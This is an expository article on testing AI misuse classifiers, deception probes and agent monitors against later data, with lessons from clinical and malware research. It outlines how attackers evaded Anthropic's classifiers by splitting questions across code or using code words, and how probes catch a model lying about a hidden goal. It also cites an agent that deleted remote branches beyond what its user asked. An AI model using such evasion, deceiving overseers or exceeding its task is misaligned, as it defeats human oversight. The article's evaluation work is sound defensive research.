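# Temporal validation of AI misuse classifiers, deception probes and agent monitors

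## The detectors, the question and the measures

Temporal validation means testing a predictive model on data from a later period than any data its developers used to build it. Medical statisticians use the term for models that estimate a patient's risk of disease or death. The same test applies to three kinds of automated detector that AI companies run alongside large language models. Misuse classifiers look for users seeking help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Deception probes look for signs that a model is lying. Agent monitors look for misconduct by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. The "watched model" is the AI model whose traffic, internal states or actions a detector examines.

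Developers build a detector from labelled examples collected up to some date. After that date, attackers try new methods, users bring new kinds of work, and companies replace the monitored model with a newer one, so figures from the old examples may overstate how well the detector works. The question is whether developers, and anyone who relies on their figures, should judge detectors only on data that arose after training ended. Medicine is a weaker precedent for such a rule than it seems, because Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise researchers against splitting their data by time while they are still developing a model.

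### What each detector takes in and puts out

A misuse classifier scores a user's prompt, the model's reply, or both for harmful use. The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a response such as a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect prompts asking Google's Gemini model for help with a cyberattack. Such a classifier should give a high score to a request for code that breaks into a company's server and a low score to a request to patch the same server. The two requests may share most of their vocabulary, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

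Classifiers can detect some misuse only when they have both the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle that disguises hydrochloric acid as "winter's breath". Without the prompt, the model's answer reads like whimsical prose. The paper's system, built at Anthropic, therefore scores each part of a reply in the context of the prompt.

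Developers can give the text to a second language model with instructions to judge it, or they can train an activation probe. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the watched model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the watched model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods. The probe classified the prompts with very low or very high scores, and a language model judged those in between. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, even though the language model handled less than a tenth of the prompts.

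A deception probe is an activation probe trained to detect lying or deceptive intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid disputes about intent by targeting knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They attribute a belief to a model on any of three grounds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their probes convert activations from six layers of the model into a number between 0 and 1. In one test, two specially trained models both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them had it, so only that model's denial was a lie. Nobody could tell from the transcripts alone which model was lying, but the probe separated the two almost perfectly.

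An agent monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and outputs a verdict or a suspicion score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky command from Claude Code, a programming agent. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and returns "block" or "allow". Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary from it because the agent could write a persuasive excuse. In one incident behind the design, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches it found on the remote server. The monitor should block that command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*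 announced that the monitor would be on by default for four subscription plans.

The categories overlap. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their deception probe as an agent monitor. After each command, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders.

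### Error rates, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a misuse classifier scores 10,000 prompts and careful review finds 100 of them harmful. The counts below are invented, and the classifier gives only three different scores.

| Score, read as a probability of harm | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9,610 | 0.1% |
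| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags the 80 prompts in the top row. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, which is 20 of 9,900, or 0.2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 60 of 80, or 75%.

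Lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes the classifier flag the middle row too. Recall rises to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 2.9%, and precision falls to 24%. Anthropic made the same trade-off in auto mode, where a slower second stage re-examines whatever a fast first stage flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless commands and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones.

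AUC, which clinical papers call the c-statistic, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the AUC in the table is 0.94. Because AUC equals the average recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, most of it comes from thresholds that no operator could tolerate. A detector can therefore have a high AUC but low recall at the false positive rates an operator would accept. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents under pressure, a probe for falsified claims reached an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

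Those figures also use different units, with recall measured per run and the false positive rate per turn. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless 50-turn runs. To compare two detectors, a reader needs to know whether each rate is per prompt, command, turn or run.

On live traffic without labels, an operator can measure only the flag rate, the share of all cases that the detector flags. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are harmful, then

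flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

When harmful use is very rare, the first term is nearly zero, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. It therefore gives almost no information about how many attacks get through.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, the middle and bottom rows are well calibrated, but only 75% of the prompts that scored 0.9 were harmful. The scores add up to an expected total of about 112 harmful prompts, while reviewers found 100. AUC is unaffected by this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. It would stay at 0.94 if the classifier gave 0.75 wherever it now gives 0.9. Calibration matters when an operator reads the score as a probability, for instance by sending every prompt with more than a 10% chance of harm to a human reviewer. It does not apply to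 a monitor that returns only "block" or "allow".

### Kinds of validation

Internal validation estimates how a model performs in the population that supplied its development data. A developer might hold back a random tenth of the labelled prompts, or use cross-validation, which splits the data into groups and tests on each group after training on the others. External validation uses a different sample, perhaps from a different setting, such as another company's product traffic. Temporal validation, as Collins and colleagues define it, tests an existing model on data from the same or a similar setting in a different period.

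That definition allows the test period to come before the training period, but for a detector the useful test is on later data. Later data are test data that first arose after the cut-off date, which is the last date of any data that developers used to train, tune or select the detector. The detector must also be frozen, meaning that its weights and threshold stay unchanged, because resetting the threshold on the new data would hide part of any decline in performance.

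Collins and colleagues treat a split by time as internal validation when a team takes both periods from one development dataset, and as external validation when a team tests a finished model on new data. Their advice against temporal validation applies to the first case. They also object to calling any model "validated", because performance varies between places and periods and no single study can establish it permanently.

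A test can be demanding without being temporal. Kramár and colleagues made sure that every test set differed in distribution from the training and validation data, and they included long prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that were not used in training. They defined those differences by prompt form and attack type, so an unfamiliar prompt may still be older than the training data.

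### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the cases a detector receives. Statisticians classify drift by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes, where X is the input and Y is the correct label.

Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the chance that a given input is harmful, stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customers' demographics change over the years. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent might be users who start pasting in whole codebases instead of writing a few lines. The definition of harm is the same, but the detector now works on inputs unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

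Prevalence drift is a change in P(Y), how common harmful cases are, while the harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that in a pandemic the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease. This kind of drift does not change recall, the false positive rate or AUC, but it does change precision, sometimes by a lot. If harmful prompts in the table fell from 100 to 10 in every 10,000, precision at the 0.5 threshold would drop from 75% to about 23%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99% of legitimate interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when attacks make up 1% of cases and 0.9% when they make up 0.01%.

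Calibration also gets worse. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, can change when prevalence changes. In the example, 23% of the prompts scoring 0.9 would now be harmful. An operator who tracks precision or overall accuracy can therefore mistake a change in the traffic for a fault in the detector. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) criticizes standard drift alarms on the same grounds, because they can go off when only prevalence has changed.

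The meaning of the label can also change, which the technical literature calls concept shift or real concept drift. The medical imaging survey's example is a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Labels can change in a similar way when an AI company tightens its usage policy. A request for a working exploit may be acceptable in March and prohibited in June. A frozen detector gives that request the same score in both months, so its verdict is wrong in one of them.

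People reacting to the detector can also cause drift. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers by scattering the pieces of a harmful question across functions in a codebase and asking the model to reassemble them. Other attackers had the model write its answer in code words. Such disguises can also give the attacker worse answers. Two attacks of this type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the two results differed, the researchers expected that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

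Reaction to a detector changes harmful inputs in ways that lower their scores, so the false negative rate rises. Harmless users have little reason to change their behaviour, so the false positive rate stays the same, and a record of false alarms does not show this rise. Data from before a detector's release cannot contain any reaction to it, even when the data are later than its cut-off date.

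## Choosing between random splits, later data, unseen sources and live attack

A developer can test a trained detector in four ways: hold back a random share of the labelled examples, test on examples from a later period, hold back everything from one source or one attack family (a group of attacks that share a technique or template), or have people attack the running system. These tests estimate performance under different conditions, and the same detector can do very well on one and badly on another. Clinical statisticians and malware researchers give opposite advice about holding out a later period.

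### Random splits

A random split, the simplest form of internal validation, tests a detector only on the kinds of case its developers have already collected. It needs no new data and exposes overfitting, in which a detector learns accidental features of its training examples that do not recur even in similar cases. A detector that does badly on a random split is unlikely to do well anywhere else.

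A good result on a random split is harder to interpret, because near-copies of the same case often land on both sides of the split. Attackers and dataset builders can put hundreds of harmful requests into one template, and a classifier may need very few of them to learn the template. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small classifier one prompt at a time on each of ten attack types that they treated as new to it. After each update, they tested it on 50 other prompts of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates. A random split of a large collection usually leaves more than two examples of each type in the training data, so it measures detection of attack types that the classifier was trained on.

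Collins and colleagues advise clinical researchers against random splits for different reasons. Holding back data leaves less to build the model with and often too little to test it, and researchers can repeat the split until they like the result. Collins and colleagues prefer resampling methods, such as cross-validation and the bootstrap. To use the bootstrap, a researcher builds the model on all the data, then draws several hundred samples with replacement and repeats the whole model-building process on each one. The rebuilt models usually do better on their own samples than on the original data. The researcher averages these differences to estimate overfitting, then subtracts that estimate from the final model's score.

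Collins and colleagues compared these methods on records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. With only a few hundred patients, the scores from a 30% test set varied widely and were too low on average, while the bootstrap came closest to the figure for the full dataset. With very large samples, the methods agreed, so a company with a hundred thousand labelled prompts can use whichever is easier to run. Neither method can detect drift that occurs after the data were collected, because both draw their test cases from the same pool as the training cases.

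### The clinical objection to holding out a later period

To test a detector on later data, developers must either wait for new cases or keep their most recent examples out of training. Collins and colleagues object to the second option, writing that temporal validation "is rarely useful and should be avoided" while researchers are still developing a model.

Suppose a hospital has ten years of patient records. A model built on the first seven years and tested on the last three describes patients and treatments that have since changed. Building it on the last three years and testing it on the first seven shows only how it would have performed in the past. Either way, some of the records contribute nothing to the model, and the researchers lose the chance to study how time itself affects the outcome. One alternative in the article is to estimate each predictor's effect from all ten years and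 the baseline risk from only the most recent years.

Collins and colleagues allow data splitting when the datasets are very large and the model, such as a deep neural network, takes too much computing to rebuild hundreds of times. They state this exception for random splits and for splits by region or hospital, but not for splits by time. Rebuilding the model takes as much computing when the split is by time, but a developer who cites the exception to justify such a split is extending their advice.

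The objection no longer applies once the model is finished. Collins and colleagues then want it tested, preferably by independent researchers, on new data that represent the people it is meant for. They also call for continual or periodic checks, because they expect performance to deteriorate. They consider it useful, even during development, to know whether performance changed over the years of the study.

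Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* why one later test is not enough. Patients differ between places, clinicians measure the same things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time, so a single external validation is "only a snapshot". In one of their examples, researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled c-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

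Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, since researchers may respond by reporting one favourable result. They recommend testing in many settings, testing locally before each new use, and monitoring afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that tests a misuse classifier on one month of new traffic learns only how the classifier performed on that product in that month.

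### The malware researchers' case for time order

Malware researchers want time order built into the original experiment. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, argue that many studies of malware classifiers report inflated scores because they mix up dates or test on an unrealistic proportion of malware. They set three constraints:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
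- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier may separate them by age, for instance by the version of Android's programming interface that they use.
- The proportion of malware in the test set must be close to the proportion in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

Kan and colleagues tested the classifiers Drebin and DeepDrebin on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Malware made up 10% of both the training and the test data.

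| How the researchers divided the apps | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation across all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps from both before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training data, but a classifier in use has to handle families that did not exist when its developers built it. The third row shows that a badly designed split can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Drebin scored 0.30 in that row, compared with 0.47 when the researchers met all the constraints.

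The proportion of malware in the test data separately affects the score. Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on 2014 data that were 90% malware. It scored 0.39 on later apps when 10% of them were malware and 0.80 when 90% were. Precision changed while recall stayed about the same, as with prevalence drift, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting recall and the false positive rate instead.

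Time order explains only part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47. The cross-validated version of Drebin trained on apps from all five years, while the time-ordered version trained only on apps from 2014, so it had less data as well as older data. The test period also lasted four years, which makes 0.47 a poor guide to performance in the first few months of use. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android result may not apply to other kinds of detector. *TESSERACT* (2018), the first version of the paper, describes the same bias as likely in other areas of security but calls for more experiments before drawing any scientific conclusion. Those experiments would need large datasets with reliable dates and a realistic estimate of how common the harmful cases are. Operators of misuse classifiers often lack that estimate because they cannot get it from the flag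 rate.

### Why the three constraints are not enough

Several TESSERACT researchers later helped write a critique of their own rules. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five classifiers on two Android datasets that covered the same years and met all three constraints. All five classifiers scored higher on the same dataset. Drebin's average F1 score in the year after training was 0.86 on that dataset and 0.70 on the other.

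One of the problems Chow and colleagues identified is "temporal luck". They trained DeepDrebin on one year of the harder dataset and tested it on the next. Across four such pairs of years, it scored 0.66, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.82. Drebin beat DeepDrebin in two pairs and lost in the other two, so a researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded that either classifier was better. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several successive splits.

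The source of the apps had a larger effect. One of the two datasets took nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a malware repository. To test the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. It scored 0.90 on new apps drawn from the stores in the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the stores so that the malware came from Google Play. The classifier had largely learned to tell the stores apart, and a time-ordered split would not have exposed this if each class still came from the same stores.

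The other problems on their list are unreliable timestamps, the rule for deciding which apps count as malware, and dataset size. Timestamps directly affect any test with later data. The classifiers' performance looked stable through 2017 and early 2018 when the researchers dated apps by build date, but all five classifiers declined when the researchers used a date close to publication.

### Why the two fields disagree, and what applies to AI detectors

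The two fields split data for different purposes. Clinical researchers hope doctors will use the model they publish, and every record they hold back from training may make it worse. Malware researchers mostly want to compare methods, so it does not matter to them that a classifier trained only on 2014 data is out of date by the end of the experiment.

An AI company can train a detector on data up to some date, test it on the following period, then retrain it on all the data and release that version. The test score then describes the company's method of building detectors, and the released detector itself remains untested. Collins and colleagues describe the bootstrap as an evaluation of the model-building process, so it has the same limitation. Repeating the test with later cutoff dates, which is called rolling-origin evaluation, also shows how much a result depended on the date chosen.

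Clinical datasets are often small, so overfitting is the main worry. More data of the same kind will reduce overfitting, but a classifier trained on data from 2014 will not have seen the malware of 2018, however large the dataset. Android researchers also have enough data to hold some back, because the archive that supplied both datasets contains more than 25 million apps.

AI companies are in between, with plenty of harmless traffic but few confirmed harmful cases. Anthropic, for example, measured the error rates of Claude Code's monitor on 10,000 harmless commands and 52 dangerous ones. Such a developer could keep a month of harmless commands out of training with almost no loss, but holding out a third of the dangerous ones could weaken the monitor. For AI detectors, the clinical warning about wasted data therefore applies mainly to harmful examples.

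Medicine also has no equivalent of the malware author, because patients do not alter their symptoms to escape a risk score. A medical model can still change its own data, since doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the outcome. People who write malware or seek help with an attack, however, have a reason to produce cases unlike the ones a detector has learned. That part of the malware researchers' argument applies most directly to misuse classifiers. For deception probes and agent monitors, new cases more obviously arise when the monitored model is replaced, which can happen without any attacker.

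The exception for models that take a lot of compute to train applies only to some detectors. A team can retrain a simple activation probe in minutes, so it has little excuse for running only one split. Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier takes far more compute, and the team may have enough for only a single large split.

The reasoning in both fields also supports testing the finished, frozen detector on later data. This takes no data away from training, but the developer has to wait for the later data and so cannot have the result on the day of release.

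### Unseen sources and attack families

A detector may learn to recognize the source of its examples instead of signs of harm, as Drebin did with the app stores. A developer can check for this by keeping a whole dataset, product or attack family out of training and testing on it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, applied this test to activation probes that detect malicious prompts. Fomin collected 18 datasets with a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912, a fall of 8.4 points. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

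Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well in cross-validation just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Dataset recognition cannot fully explain the gap, however, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin also does not attribute the gap to particular shortcuts. Removing 14 features that seemed specific to certain datasets hardly changed the AUC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

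The overall AUC also gives little indication of how a probe will perform on a new source, because results vary widely between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of the malicious prompts in one unseen dataset and 43% in another. It also flagged 17% of the ordinary emails in a collection from the energy company Enron. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the prompts in the dataset where the Llama probe caught 99%.

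Clinical researchers use the same procedure, which they call internal-external cross-validation. Collins and colleagues recommend it because the final model still uses all the data. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. Its developers left out each of nine UK regions in turn, and the c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. The differences between prompt datasets evidently affected the probes much more than the differences between regions affected this model.

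Medical models can learn shortcuts too. Van Calster and colleagues describe one that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78 on a random split. The figure fell to 0.52, little better than chance, when researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age and sex, and scans on details such as scanner type.

The value of leave-one-dataset-out testing depends on the datasets. Fomin warns that if their creators used similar methods, the result will understate the drop in performance that an operator should expect in use. If the datasets do not resemble real traffic, the error could go in either direction. The procedure also does not order the datasets by date, so the one left out may be older than those used for training.

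A developer can leave out attack types in the same way. Yang and colleagues rewrote 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts with each of three published attack methods. They then ran the original and rewritten prompts through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, an openly available misuse classifier from Meta. It flagged 72% of the original prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts rewritten with each method. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% figure is about 7% to 20%, so chance cannot explain the drop from 72%.

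This comparison used no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate. It also isn't a test on later data. Yang and colleagues call the attacks unseen because Llama Guard's training focused on unsafe requests in natural language, and the papers they cite for the attack methods date from 2023 and 2024.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind evaluated their Gemini probes on nine test sets, which included several kinds of unfamiliar data. They trained on data of the same general kind for only five of the sets. The table shows the errors of the probe they selected for further study.

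| Test set | Same kind of data in training? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | |
| Short, ordinary prompts | Yes | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | Yes | 6.7% |
| Security conversations over several turns | Yes | 11.5% |
| Very long, ordinary prompts | No | 1.2% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26.3% |
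| Very long attacks | No | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | 42.5% |

The probe did not always make more errors on unfamiliar kinds of data. It missed a larger share of the multi-turn attacks, which had counterparts in its training data, than of the very long ones, which did not. Kramár and colleagues had designed it to handle long prompts. A simpler probe trained on the same short prompts missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. The probe in the table may look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked it after comparing designs on the same test sets.

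The paper's main text does not describe any test set as later than the training data. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. For the known jailbreaks, the researchers applied public methods to attack prompts from the test data. These tests are good evidence of how the probe handles a new product, longer prompts and established attack methods, but they do not show how it would perform on prompts from the following year.

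### Live attack

In a live attack, or red-teaming exercise, people try to get harmful requests past a detector, see how it responds and try again. Only this test can estimate how much effort an attacker needs, because the test cases in the others do not change in response to the detector.

Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers++ in this way. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The researchers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a whole range of harmful questions. An attack that succeeded on only some of the eight questions would not have counted, so some harmful answers may have got through. The result also cannot be converted into a recall figure, because the attempts were not a random sample of what attackers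 will do.

Whether attackers adapt to a released detector arguably matters more than when the test data was written. For example, harmful prompts written a month before the cut-off date by people who could try out an early version of the detector don't count as later data. They are still probably a harder test than harmful prompts written a month after the cut-off by people who know nothing about the detector.

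Published results support this view. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The attacks their selected probe missed most often had been rewritten by a language model. Even these were not fully adaptive, because the model rewrote each one in a single step without feedback.

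Red-teaming still cannot replace testing on later data. It involves no ordinary users, so it cannot show whether a detector has started to flag a new and harmless kind of work. It is expensive, and the result depends on the testers' skill, time and incentives. If no attack succeeds, the detector may be strong or the testers may have missed something. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because new attack methods appear and the company may change the detector or the model it monitors.

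Little is known about how drift and deliberate evasion combine. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of more than a decade of Android apps, points out that researchers have studied both extensively, but mostly separately. A detector that has lost accuracy with age might also be easier to evade. If so, a red-teaming result from the week of release would eventually overstate its robustness, even if attackers learned nothing new.

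### Matching the tests to the claim

The right combination depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable tests | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has not overfitted | Cross-validation, or a random split if the dataset is large | Recall at the operating false positive rate |
| The method of building detectors copes with change | Rolling-origin evaluation over several dates | The mean and spread across periods |
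| The released detector still works | The frozen detector on data from after its release, repeated regularly | Recall and false positive rate for each period |
| It will work on a new product | Leave-one-source-out, then a test on that product's own traffic | The result for each source, including the worst |
| It can detect unfamiliar kinds of attack | Leave-one-attack-family-out | Recall for each family |
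| A determined attacker will struggle to get past it | Live attack on the version in use | Hours spent, the standard for success, and any successes |

Most companies that release a misuse classifier want to claim that it resists attackers, which requires a live attack, and that it rarely interrupts ordinary users, which requires a test on recent harmless traffic. Harmless traffic is plentiful, so a company can repeat the second test every month. A team with only a few dozen examples of deception will probably learn more by leaving one type of deception out of training at a time and testing on it, then training on all the examples, than by reserving its newest examples for a single test.

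Developers should also change one condition at a time where they can. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% on a random split and 60% on next year's prompts from a different product. The drop could come from the change of year or the change of product. A third test, on next year's prompts from the original product, would separate the two. If recall there is still close to 90%, the developer needs examples from the new product more than newer examples from the old one.

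## Setting the cut-off date and judging whether the separation is adequate

A developer who wants to test a detector on later data must first decide when the earlier data ended. The earlier data includes everything the developer used to train the detector, set its threshold and choose between versions. Many detectors also contain a language model, whose training data counts too. The cut-off date is the latest date in any of this data, because all of it can carry information about the test cases into the detector. Each test case also has several dates: the day the attack first appeared, the day the company logged it and the day a reviewer labelled it.

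### When the detector's data end

Developers have to keep test data out of more than training, as a hospital study shows. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, used records from 2022 and 2023 to build a model that predicts positive blood cultures, and tested it on 11,898 records from 2024. They kept the 2024 records out of training, tuning, calibration and the choice of threshold, and filled in each missing 2024 laboratory result with the median from the earlier years.

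After seeing which inputs mattered most in the 2024 data, Huang and colleagues added a simpler model with three inputs. They fitted it entirely to the older records, and it reached an AUC of 0.757 on the 2024 ones. They do not count that figure as an independent validation, because the 2024 data had guided their choice of inputs. By the same rule, a team that trains five probes on data up to March and keeps whichever does best on June traffic has a cut-off date of 30 June.

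A misuse classifier built on a language model also depends on that model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns from text collected mostly from the web. If people had already posted and discussed an attack online, the model may associate it with misuse before the developer supplies any labels.

Companies publish a "knowledge cutoff" for their models, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this date is a guide for users, not a guarantee. It may cover only pretraining, while later stages of training add newer information. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues cannot rule out a lucky guess,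 because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October.

One approach is to treat a model's release date as a strict upper limit on its knowledge, provided its weights and system prompt do not change afterwards, and to allow a few months after the stated cutoff as a precaution in case its knowledge extends past that date. *Dated Data* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a model's knowledge of a source stops before the stated cutoff because its training text contained many old copies. That error does little harm here, since it only leads a developer to discard some usable test cases.

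Developers cannot undo the exposure with instructions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that language models told to ignore their knowledge of later events may still benefit from it when forecasting. Models also have different cut-off dates, so *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, filters its questions separately for each model. To compare two classifiers on the same test set, a developer needs cases later than both cut-off dates.

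### When a test case first appeared

An entry in a company's log shows only that an attack existed by that day. Malware researchers have the same problem with VirusTotal, a service that scans files people submit to it. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) note that a program may be much older than its first submission, and cite earlier work in which other antivirus vendors saw files up to 100 days sooner. The compile date inside a program is unreliable, because attackers forge it and some ordinary software tools replace it. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to estimate the first submission date from a program's contents, but none of them put the files in a useful order, so a developer who doesn't record dates probably can't recover them later.

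Dating attacks by when they were logged makes old attacks look new. The detector may have learned such an attack from its training data, so counting it as new inflates recall. A developer can reduce the error by searching older logs, public forums and published jailbreak collections for the earliest copy of each attack.

For some purposes, however, the log date is the right one. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, another version of their critique, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compare the dates when an app was built, published in a store and collected by an archive. They recommend the publication date for representing what a store contained at a given time, because old malware keeps circulating for years. The equivalent for a misuse classifier is the day a prompt reached the product.

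Chow and colleagues also give a reason to save dated copies of logs. They used the same rules to sample Android malware with build dates from 2014 to 2018 from an archive as it stood in 2019 and again as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Those samples would probably be easier for a classifier trained on 2014 data to detect.

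Privacy measures can also scramble dates. The hospital dataset MIMIC-IV hides identities by shifting each patient's dates by a random amount. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* had to reconstruct approximate admission dates to split the data by time. A company that shifts the dates in its chat logs this way would have the same problem.

A developer should train on the labels as they stood on the cut-off date, because reviewers' verdicts change. *Don't Pick the Cherry* (2019) rechecked a collection of Android apps and found that about 38% of those first labelled harmless later counted as malicious under the same rule. A correction made in June to the label of a March prompt may reflect an attack that reviewers only understood in June, so using the correction moves the cut-off date to June. Test labels can be the most recent available.

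### Copies that cross the cut-off date

Even when all the dates are correct, a test prompt may be a near-copy of a training prompt, which makes it artificially easy. Developers can search for identical text, prompts with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), shared templates, and the same request disguised in different ways.

Each search can miss something. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) trained activation probes to flag harmful prompts and jailbreaks, and tried to keep all versions of a request on the same side of the train-test split. But for two attack methods, their records listed the disguised request as the original, so the plain requests behind 186 of the 1,008 test jailbreaks also appeared in the training data.

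Fomin searched the 18 prompt datasets for exact copies shared between datasets and found an overlap of 10.5%, all of it harmless text such as stock instructions and email headers. These copies can make the false positive rate look too low, but they cannot lower the measured rate of missed attacks.

Overlap between training and test data sometimes makes little difference to the results. About 9% of the 2024 records in the blood-culture study came from patients who also appeared in the earlier data, and Huang and colleagues got similar results without those records. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The classifier's accuracy was 97.2% on attacks that reused components of the training templates and 97.6% on attacks built from new components. Both sets of attacks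 used the same two kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect attacks that use an unfamiliar kind.

The simplest remedy is to report results with and without the copies. Deleting them would be a mistake, because an old jailbreak that someone pastes into a product in August is still real August traffic. The copies belong in an estimate of performance on current traffic, but not in one of performance on new attacks.

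### What a drop on new prompts can show

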